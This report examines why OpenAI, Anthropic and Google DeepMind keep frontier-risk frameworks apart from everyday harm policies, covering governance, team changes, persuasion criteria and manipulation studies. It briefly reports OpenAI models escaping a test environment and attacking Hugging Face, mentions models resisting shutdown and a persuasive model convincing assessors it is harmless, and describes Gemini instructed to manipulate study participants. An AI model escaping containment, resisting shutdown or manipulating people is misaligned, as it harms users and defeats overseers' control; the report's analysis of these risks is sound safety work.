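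All three frameworks covered biological threats, cyberattacks and some form of autonomy, but none included a threshold for bias, harassment, privacy or self-harm. The GPT-4 card had not specified which results could stop a launch for any of its twelve risks. The frameworks publicly specified such results for a few of those risks.

### Research that kept the harms together

Other researchers at Google DeepMind were meanwhile developing a single system for evaluating all these harms. In October 2023, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) argued that testing a model's abilities is necessary but not enough to establish whether it is safe, because harm also depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and in what surroundings. The paper proposed evaluating each risk at three layers and used misinformation to illustrate them.

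- **Capability:** testers examine the model and its components, for example by measuring how often it produces false statements.
- **Human interaction:** researchers study people using the model, for example to find out whether they believe the false statements and whether a label on AI-generated content helps.
- **Systemic impact:** researchers look for effects on society, the economy or the environment, such as a loss of trust in shared sources of news.

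Different organisations can work on the layers at the same time. Weidinger and colleagues made model developers mainly responsible for testing capabilities and application makers mainly responsible for studying users. They thought governments and other outside groups were often best placed to assess effects on society. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make both models and applications, so under this scheme they are mainly responsible for the first two layers.

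The paper's taxonomy has six areas of harm and groups catastrophic harms with other kinds. "Malicious Use" includes cyberattacks and weapons development as well as fraud and defamation. "Information & Safety Harms" covers both instructions for making a new biological hazard and leaks of private data. The researchers wrote that ethics and safety had historically been separate research communities, partly because one studied present harms and the other studied future ones. They thought advances in generative AI were bringing the two closer, since both now concerned the same systems and increasingly the same time period. They also thought a risk area such as bias persists as models improve but takes new forms, so researchers should follow it from one generation of models to the next.

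Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations they knew of that had been applied to generative AI systems. Most tested capabilities, and few studied users or society. About three-quarters of the evaluations covered only text, four covered audio and none covered video. Coverage was patchy even for bias, which Shevlane and colleagues had given as an example of something developers could already measure. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent people, 17% dealt with links between occupations and gender, treated as either male or female. Religion, age, disability and social class received little attention. In 2023, tests were lacking for many familiar harms as well as for extreme risks.

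Shevlane and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues agreed that testing a model reveals little about harms that depend on wider social forces. Shevlane's group therefore left those harms out, while Weidinger's group included them and asked for other kinds of evidence. Which response is better depends partly on the harm. Few people could make a biological weapon without expert help, so what a model can explain is likely to matter a great deal. The effect of a false news story depends far more on who reads it and whom they trust. The frameworks took some context into account by comparing a model's help with existing resources and distinguishing novices from experts. Anthropic also suggested experiments comparing people with and without access to a model, which would belong to the human interaction layer. None of the three frameworks required evidence about effects on society as a whole.

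A second paper, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, came out in April 2024, a month before Google DeepMind's framework, and described how the company evaluated its own models, particularly Gemini Ultra. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) distinguished "established harms", such as bias, privacy violations and dangers to children, from "emerging risks", such as AI-assisted production of biological weapons. They reported that different research and policy communities often work on the two kinds, but that evaluating them is "largely a shared enterprise", with common methods, infrastructure and institutions. They urged researchers to work together rather than in "silos".

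One shared method is to separate development evaluations from assurance evaluations. In development evaluations, the people building a model test it repeatedly to see whether it is improving. In assurance evaluations, other staff test the model with prompts the builders have not seen, before the company decides whether to release it. Keeping the prompts secret matters because a model can come to do well on a familiar test without becoming any safer. This problem affects tests for hate speech as much as tests for help with weapons. The paper also recommends outside testers for both kinds of risk, and a mix of automatic tests, human raters and experts.

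The institutions were only partly shared. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed Google DeepMind's work on ethical and safety grounds, while an AGI Safety Council dealt with extreme risks (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). Weidinger and colleagues wrote that both councils could request new research. In their example, reviews of early models that handled images as well as text led staff to develop better tests for discriminatory bias, an established harm. They gave no equally detailed example of a bias-testing method being used in weapons testing, or the reverse. Their claim that collaboration helps is informed by their own work, but the paper does not compare joint teams with separate ones.

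Some of the same people took part in both lines of work. Iason Gabriel co-wrote the Shevlane paper and both evaluation papers, and Allan Dafoe, another of Shevlane's co-authors, was a senior author of the 2024 paper. The framework that Google DeepMind published in May 2024 was also consistent with what its researchers had written in April, because a company can use the same testing methods for every harm and still reserve its capability thresholds for a few. The 2024 paper describes assurance tests that Google DeepMind ran before release decisions, but it specifies no score on hate speech or child safety that would have held back Gemini's release.

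### What governments asked for

Governments began with a list of commitments that covered both kinds of harm. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release for dangers in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and for broader effects on society. They also promised to report publicly on security and societal risks, including effects on fairness and bias, and to prioritize research on discrimination and privacy. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists misuse, societal risks and national security together in the testing promise. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law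 firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that the companies agreed to protect children and to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who usually deal with abuse by users.

The White House commitments contain no capability thresholds and no promise to stop if a test goes badly. In their frameworks, Anthropic later noted that the commitments overlapped substantially with its level 2 safeguards, and OpenAI presented its own framework as one more way of meeting them.

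By then the British government was promoting what it called responsible capability scaling, an idea closer to the companies' new frameworks. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the government, Anthropic wrote that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Britain then hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that the signatories included the United States and China.

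The Bletchley Declaration mentions both groups of harms but goes further on those from the most capable models. A passage quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* recognises that fairness, bias mitigation and privacy, among other matters, need attention, and welcomes work on them in existing international forums. For the most capable models, the declaration acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Alice Chambers reported for *Technology Record*. The paragraph on developers in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* states that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing. It encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, especially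 to prevent misuse and loss of control.

Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, governments asked companies to write their own frameworks. Each company that signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. The company would not develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep it below the thresholds. The commitments define "frontier AI" but not "severe risks", so each company could largely decide which harms its framework would cover.

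Bias does not appear in the Seoul commitments. Societal risks appear only once, as a research priority in a list of existing good practices that the companies reaffirmed. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

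Sixteen companies signed the commitments on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written the kind of document they were promising, and the commitments extended the practice to companies such as Amazon, Meta and Zhipu.ai. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release announcing the agreement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices like the Preparedness Framework. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, another signatory, counted misinformation, data security and bias among "the most pressing concerns", and wanted companies to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause problems.

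## Why separate teams came to own the two sets of rules

Each framework needed people to run the tests, write up the results and advise on whether to release a model. OpenAI gave the job to a dedicated team, and Google DeepMind had a separate council for extreme risks. Anthropic separates the work less clearly, because the team that writes its usage policy also assesses weapons and cyber risks. The companies have explained their choice of risk categories in more detail than their choice of teams, so any account of why they split the work is partly inference.

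### OpenAI

In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI assigned most of the practical work to a Preparedness team. The team would do research, test models, forecast risks, keep a scorecard of the risk level in each category, run safety drills and help arrange outside audits. It would report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, a new body with members from across the company. When recommending protections, it would consult other teams, including Safety Systems, Security, Policy Research and Superalignment. Superalignment's job was to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. OpenAI had therefore divided even the work on catastrophic risk between a team that measured dangerous abilities and a team that sought ways to control future systems.

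OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, the same month the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's criticism of OpenAI's safety culture. Later that year, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years and did not think OpenAI was ready for the technology it was trying to build.

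Safety Systems outlasted both teams. Johannes Heidecke took over from Lilian Weng as its head in 2024, and his job covered both sets of rules, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). He worked on rule-based rewards, the kind of training OpenAI had used to teach GPT-4 when to refuse, and on the preparedness tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

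The status of the Preparedness team is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the different subjects. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different dangers, but the accounts disagree on whether those people are still a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, though on OpenAI's account at least Jain would have it.

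The Safety Advisory Group has been more stable, and it still has a role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document of May 2026. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group approves OpenAI's descriptions of how each danger could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear, and recommends whether to release the model. It cannot block a release, because OpenAI specifies that the company's leaders may decide without the group and that it has no power to "filibuster". Those leaders also appoint the members for one-year terms and choose the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group.

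OpenAI has also looked for advice outside the company. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported a plan for a Frontier Risk Council that would bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with OpenAI's teams.

OpenAI changed how it divided work among its teams almost every year, but it kept its usage policies and its Preparedness Framework as separate documents throughout.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team made up of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the Usage Policy, advises the people who train Claude, and investigates misuse. It also runs three kinds of test before a release:

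- **Safety evaluations** check whether a model follows the Usage Policy on subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grades.
- **Bias evaluations** compare the model's answers to opposing political viewpoints, and look for answers that change when a prompt mentions someone's gender, race or religion.
- **Risk assessments** measure how much a model would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons. Anthropic carries these out with government bodies and private companies.

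The risk assessments resemble the capability tests in a frontier framework. The team also uses a "Unified Harm Framework", which sorts harms into physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy harms. Anthropic uses it to help think about how likely and how widespread a misuse would be, and says it is not a formal grading system. The framework covers both fraud and biological attacks, but of the two, only biological attacks have a capability threshold.

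Other groups at Anthropic do research. On its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, Anthropic says its researchers investigate possible future risks, such as AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. It refers readers to the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science blogs for some of the results. Its research on societal impacts covers topics such as discriminatory answers and political even-handedness. The Societal Impacts and Alignment groups worked together on the 2022 red-teaming study.

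The Responsible Scaling Policy has its own line of accountability. Version 1.0 created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company carried out the policy. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports every three to six months, explaining whether it should continue developing and releasing its models. It shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, and outside parties can review them.

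The two sets of rules are also separate in the three main channels through which Anthropic's staff can report safety concerns:

- an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services harmfully;
- a general forum for suggesting safety improvements;
- an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the company's commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Customers are usually the ones who engage in harmful use, and the company may have to stop it quickly. Any breach of the scaling policy is committed by Anthropic itself, so an employee who reports one may be accusing a manager. That would be a good reason to make the reporting channel anonymous, though Anthropic does not cite it. The company says it has confidentiality protections so that staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. An employee who thought Anthropic was enforcing its Usage Policy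 badly would have no dedicated channel and would presumably use the general forum.

OpenAI employees who suspect a breach of the Preparedness Framework can report it under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although OpenAI limits what it shares about highly sensitive matters.

### Google DeepMind

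In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. By 2024, Google DeepMind had the two review bodies that Weidinger and colleagues described, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council. The councils' remits resembled the division between harm policies and frontier frameworks, but researchers largely shared the testing.

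Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework names neither council. It refers instead to "the appropriate governance function", which must judge the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model that has reached a capability threshold. For models that reach a threshold for machine-learning research or misalignment, this function must also approve high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. It can allow a small release to trusted testers without a full capability assessment. If Google makes an important change to a safety case after release, the case goes back to this function.

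Google describes its governance structure in a single paragraph, saying that it allocates responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating concerns. Outsiders can therefore find out which decisions need approval but not who gives it. The two councils may still be doing this work, since Google could have chosen a general term to avoid revising the document whenever it reorganised. The first version of the framework was Google DeepMind's, but version 3.1 describes the practices as Google's, which suggests that people outside the laboratory now share responsibility.

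### Research communities and hiring

One explanation is that the companies gave each set of rules to the people who already knew the subject. Their hiring shows signs of the old divide between ethics and safety researchers. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had employed many "AGI safety" researchers since its founding, because of the risk that future systems could escape human control. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes people with experience of enforcement and threat intelligence, and it consults outside experts on terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health. No company has said it divided the work along these lines, so the link between hiring and ownership is an inference.

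This explanation fits the timing poorly. OpenAI employed AGI safety researchers for years while it had only one list of harms, so their presence alone cannot account for the second set of rules. Some people also worked on both content rules and dangerous capabilities. Heidecke did so at OpenAI after joining as a safety analyst in 2021, and Iason Gabriel's papers at Google DeepMind covered both. Having two research communities probably made it easier to set up separate teams, but it did not prevent the companies from combining them.

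### Testing methods

Tests for dangerous capabilities need models and facilities that other safety tests do not, which can justify specialist teams. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best tools available, and may commission laboratory studies. Its biological tests cover five stages of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. To test compliance with its Usage Policy, by contrast, Anthropic uses obvious violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations.

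In 2023 OpenAI gave three reasons for assessing each danger separately. Training a model for a specific misuse may reveal abilities that a general test would miss, and models may improve faster in one area than in another. Separate categories also let specialists design tests and protections for their own field. These reasons apply as much to separating cyberattacks from biological weapons as to separating either from fraud. They support having a research leader for each danger, as OpenAI says it now has, but they do not explain why one team should handle all the catastrophic risks and other teams the rest.

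The two kinds of testing have also become more alike. OpenAI used to judge its protections by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. In 2025 it called that approach flawed and began to assess each safeguard separately. Its suggested measures include how often users get round the model's refusals, how quickly the company fixes a known weakness, and how many accounts a tester can open without being caught. The safeguards include banning users who break the usage policies. Running these checks for biological weapons takes much the same skills as enforcing rules against fraud.

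### Thresholds a company can commit to

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model has to be able to tell when the promise applies, which is easier with a short list of dangers and a test for each. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted "a relatively compact set" of categories, partly for "operational efficiencies". Since 2025 it has tracked a danger only if, among other conditions, it can measure the relevant ability. Harassment and bias are hard to handle this way, because models at every level of ability produce some of both and people disagree about individual cases, as Anthropic found in 2022.

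OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 is the best evidence that such a promise can have an effect. On 7 August, the company determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) linked the pause to the framework's commitment on Critical models and reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

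A threshold was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI attributed its new urgency to both the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. It also continued some Astra training under stricter security. In April 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it was still promising the update.

The commitments are also weaker than they may appear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praised the document's structure but objected that it did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would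 not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic no longer treats its thresholds as absolute conditions for release, yet it still keeps its scaling policy separate from its Usage Policy. A wish for firm commitments therefore cannot be the only reason for having two documents. It also does little to explain why separate teams own them, since one team could manage both a short list of thresholds and a long list of usage rules.

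### Government demand

The Seoul commitments cannot explain the first frameworks, which came earlier. The White House commitments gave the companies no particular reason to separate bias from biosecurity. Britain's promotion of responsible capability scaling in 2023 may have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, but the idea came from a nonprofit. OpenAI credits the proposal for responsible scaling policies to METR, which grew out of ARC's evaluations team.

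Governments seem to have had more influence once the frameworks existed. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists the public commitments that relate to each part of its work. It lists the Seoul commitments on frontier AI beside the Responsible Scaling Policy and its risk assessments. For research on discrimination and emotional effects, it lists a different Seoul pledge, addressed to businesses, and the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The G7 code also appears beside the scaling policy, so the commitments and company policies do not match one to one.

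Laws have since given the companies a stronger reason to maintain documents about catastrophic risk. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI followed in May 2026. The laws came too late to explain how the companies organised themselves in 2023, and they cover different dangers from the companies' own lists. For example, OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its compliance framework, although it had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

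### Commercial and reputational motives

A company can launch products more freely if only a few problems can stop a release. There is some evidence that the companies had this in mind. OpenAI hoped in 2023 that protections tailored to each danger would reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions", and in its 2025 framework it tells the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Google writes that its framework "enables Google's AI innovation and deployment". Reputation may also matter, since Anthropic presents its scaling policy as a model for safety standards across the industry. These statements show that the companies wanted to limit disruption and set an example, but it remains an inference that anyone left bias or self-harm out of a framework to protect a launch.

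Reports about OpenAI's internal politics also offer little support for the idea that the company favoured work on catastrophic risk at the expense of everyday harms. In the account that OpenAI disputes, Constantin wrote that the company described the break-up of the Preparedness team as streamlining before a stock market listing. Two years earlier, Leike had complained that products were taking priority over safety. Both reports describe setbacks for teams that worked on catastrophic risk. If the reports are accurate, they suggest commercial pressure on safety work in general.

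The frameworks have also placed burdens on the companies. OpenAI said its tighter security in 2026 had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Everyday harms can affect a launch without any framework. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Anthropic said that before launch it developed new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

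## 2025: deciding which harms count as severe

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, tracked four categories of danger but included no criteria for choosing them. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, set five criteria, and OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not meet all five. That September, Google DeepMind added a similar danger, harmful manipulation, to its framework. Both companies had studied whether their models could change people's minds, but they differed over what kind of damage a frontier framework should cover and whether tests before release are the right way to catch it.

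### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its 2023 definition of catastrophic risk used the same dollar figure but described the victims only as "many individuals". Shevlane and colleagues had also proposed counting disruption to the social and political order, the kind of damage people usually fear from mass persuasion, but OpenAI's definition does not include it.

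A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures for each release the framework covers, if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes through which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** At least one plausible scenario would cause severe harm as defined above.
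4. **Net new:** Nobody could currently bring about the outcome without frontier AI, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as a baseline.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the list. The second criterion depends on how good the available tests are, while the other four describe the danger itself. A danger can therefore be plausible and extremely severe but still not qualify. OpenAI created "Research Categories" for such dangers and promises to work out how the harm could happen, invest in better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

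OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this second list. It explained that much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse to help with such weapons and tests the refusals. OpenAI also split up its old category of model autonomy. It now tracks self-improvement, which it considers plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It moved a model's ability to survive and copy itself to the research list because it judged the scenarios not yet mature enough.

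OpenAI did not publish a point-by-point check of each tracked category, but its thresholds and tests cover most of the points for biological weapons. The causal chain is short. If a model teaches a novice to make a known agent, attacks by terrorist groups become more likely and more frequent. The harm could be severe, since OpenAI estimates that a new agent in the most dangerous class could kill millions. It would also be net new if the novice could not have made the weapon with the tools of 2021. On remedies, OpenAI writes that society has few safeguards against such a new agent, and it noted in 2023 that defences such as vaccines would be much weaker or nonexistent.

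Measurement is harder, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test that the company designed with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained to answer without refusing. The test measured knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. But if people answer more questions about making a pathogen correctly with a model, that is fairly direct evidence that the model could help someone make one.

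### Persuasion as a tracked category

Persuasion was one of the four original categories. OpenAI reasoned in 2023 that strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. It argued that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort. The four persuasion grades, from Low to Critical, therefore compared models with human persuaders of increasing skill.

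OpenAI compared a Medium model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. It thought a High model could dramatically affect elections, and that a Critical one, able to convince almost anyone, would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation states and extracting secrets. The category also included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently written that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

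OpenAI applied this scale to GPT-4o, setting the thresholds in advance and testing the model's text and voice separately. For text, it compared articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers, measuring how each affected people's opinions on selected political topics. Overall the model was no more persuasive than the writers, but it did better in three of twelve cases, which put it just inside the Medium range.

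The voice study had more than 3,800 participants, all in US states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe. OpenAI compared how GPT-4o and people affected participants' hypothetical party preferences, using both audio clips and conversations. The model's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. In a second survey a week later, the effect was 0.8% for the model's conversations and -0.72% for its clips, so little if any of the change had lasted. After that survey, participants heard clips supporting the opposite side, to limit any influence on their real views. OpenAI rated the voice version Low.

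OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in every other category. A model's overall rating was its highest in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o Medium overall. This did not affect the launch, since only a High score would have required OpenAI to hold the model back until safeguards lowered the score.

Harm policies also covered some persuasion risks. Outside testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and they worried that an emotional voice could make these more convincing. In response, OpenAI cited the results of the persuasion study and pointed out that its usage policies prohibit intentionally deceiving others.

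### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed three other ways to deal with persuasion: the Model Spec, restrictions on using the company's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The investigations include detecting and disrupting influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion, often by people who hide their identities.

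In the framework, OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. The first is that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI mentioned its role on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops a standard for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. The second is that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", though OpenAI did not specify which criteria they fail.

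Persuasion seems to meet the first criterion, since OpenAI's 2023 table described how a highly persuasive model could change the outcome of an election. There is also a good case that it meets the fourth, because a lower cost can make an outcome net new, and OpenAI had created the persuasion category because models could make persuasion almost free.

The other three criteria are harder to meet. The GPT-4o study showed that a company can measure shifts in opinion, but survey results are weak evidence of how much damage a model could do in an election. A rigged or manipulated election could also ruin a democracy without directly killing anyone or costing a definite sum. It would then fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless it led to something like a war or an economic collapse. Finally, a propaganda campaign usually takes time to work, which gives opponents, journalists and platforms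 a chance to respond. Most harm to individual chatbot users, such as self-harm, is just as hard to fit into these criteria.

After the change, OpenAI would no longer assess models for persuasion before release and would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) in Fortune. A persuasion score could therefore no longer delay a launch. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion, along with models' effects on emotional well-being. However, it did not make persuasion a Research Category, so it did not make the specific promises about persuasion that it had made about nuclear weapons.

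### The reaction

Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, mostly described the change rather than criticising it. He told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or deal with it through its existing rules on models and their use. He added that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics, where the persuasive power of AI was still disputed.

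Others were more critical. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more broadly that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting close to posing it.

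Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the most detailed objection. He accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI could deal with Medium persuasion, but he did not believe any social response could cope with a model at the top of the old scale, which could convince almost anyone of almost anything. He thought the fifth criterion was the only technical ground for the exclusion, and he considered it partly reasonable, because a company can sensibly leave out harms that people can correct later. But persuaded people may not want to correct anything, and a sufficiently persuasive model might even convince the people assessing it that it was harmless. Mowshowitz also argued that a preparedness framework should track dangers long before they become serious.

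An AI safety researcher at another organisation defended OpenAI's decision, telling Fortune anonymously that it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk was hard to evaluate before release, and was vaguer and more ambivalent than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. To illustrate the ambivalence, Goldman and Kahn cited a finding by researchers at Cornell and MIT that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

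Later research has strengthened both sides. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. In 2024, OpenAI found no such advantage overall for GPT-4o, and its old scale defined Medium by typical human writing, so that result is out of date. But the paper also cites evidence that models persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts. A test that measured only how often people change their minds would rate a model that informs them well as highly dangerous.

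### Google DeepMind's different category

Google DeepMind's researchers dealt with this problem by separating manipulation from other persuasion. The company's ethics and safety research had covered the subject repeatedly. The 2021 taxonomy listed disinformation and the danger that users would trust chatbots too much, and Shevlane and colleagues included persuasion and manipulation in their 2023 list of nine dangerous abilities. In 2024 a group that was led by Seliem El-Sayed and included Shevlane published a paper on how generative AI persuades people and the harms that can result.

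Akbulut and colleagues adopt that paper's distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons that they are free to reject. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Under this account, manipulation always causes what the researchers call process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the new belief or action is against the person's interests.

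Google DeepMind brought this work into its frontier framework on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially over the course of interactions with the model, in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. The misuse must result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition does not require the harm to be immediate or impossible to repair, so a slow campaign could qualify.

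A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations for this danger, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The category is still tentative. Google DeepMind (2026) called the new level exploratory in March, and Google kept harmful manipulation among its misuse levels when it revised the framework in April.

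OpenAI removed persuasion from its frontier framework and left it to rules and monitoring, while Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for manipulation, a similar danger that its ethics researchers had already worked on. Laura Weidinger was lead author of the 2021 taxonomy and a co-author of the 2026 paper on testing for manipulation.

### Testing manipulation on people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Roughly a third then read a set of cards that favoured one option. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one option. With some of these participants, the model was also instructed to use particular manipulative techniques, and with the others, not to deceive anyone or invent information.

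Everyone then gave their view again and made two decisions that appeared to have real consequences. The charities, investment funds and food supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

| Subject | Decisions | Result compared with reading cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition; donate part of a bonus | With either instruction, more people strengthened or reversed their view and signed; no significant difference in donations |
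| Finance | Consult an adviser; invest part of a bonus | With either instruction, more people strengthened or reversed their view and invested; no significant difference in consulting an adviser |
| Health | Consult an adviser; give up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement | More people reversed their view when the model had orders to manipulate; fewer strengthened it when the model did not; no significant difference in either decision |

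The researchers also used another AI model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the conversations about public policy, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet Gemini often changed people's views and behaviour about equally under both conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the direction the model argued for, while disparaging other groups correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory because the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

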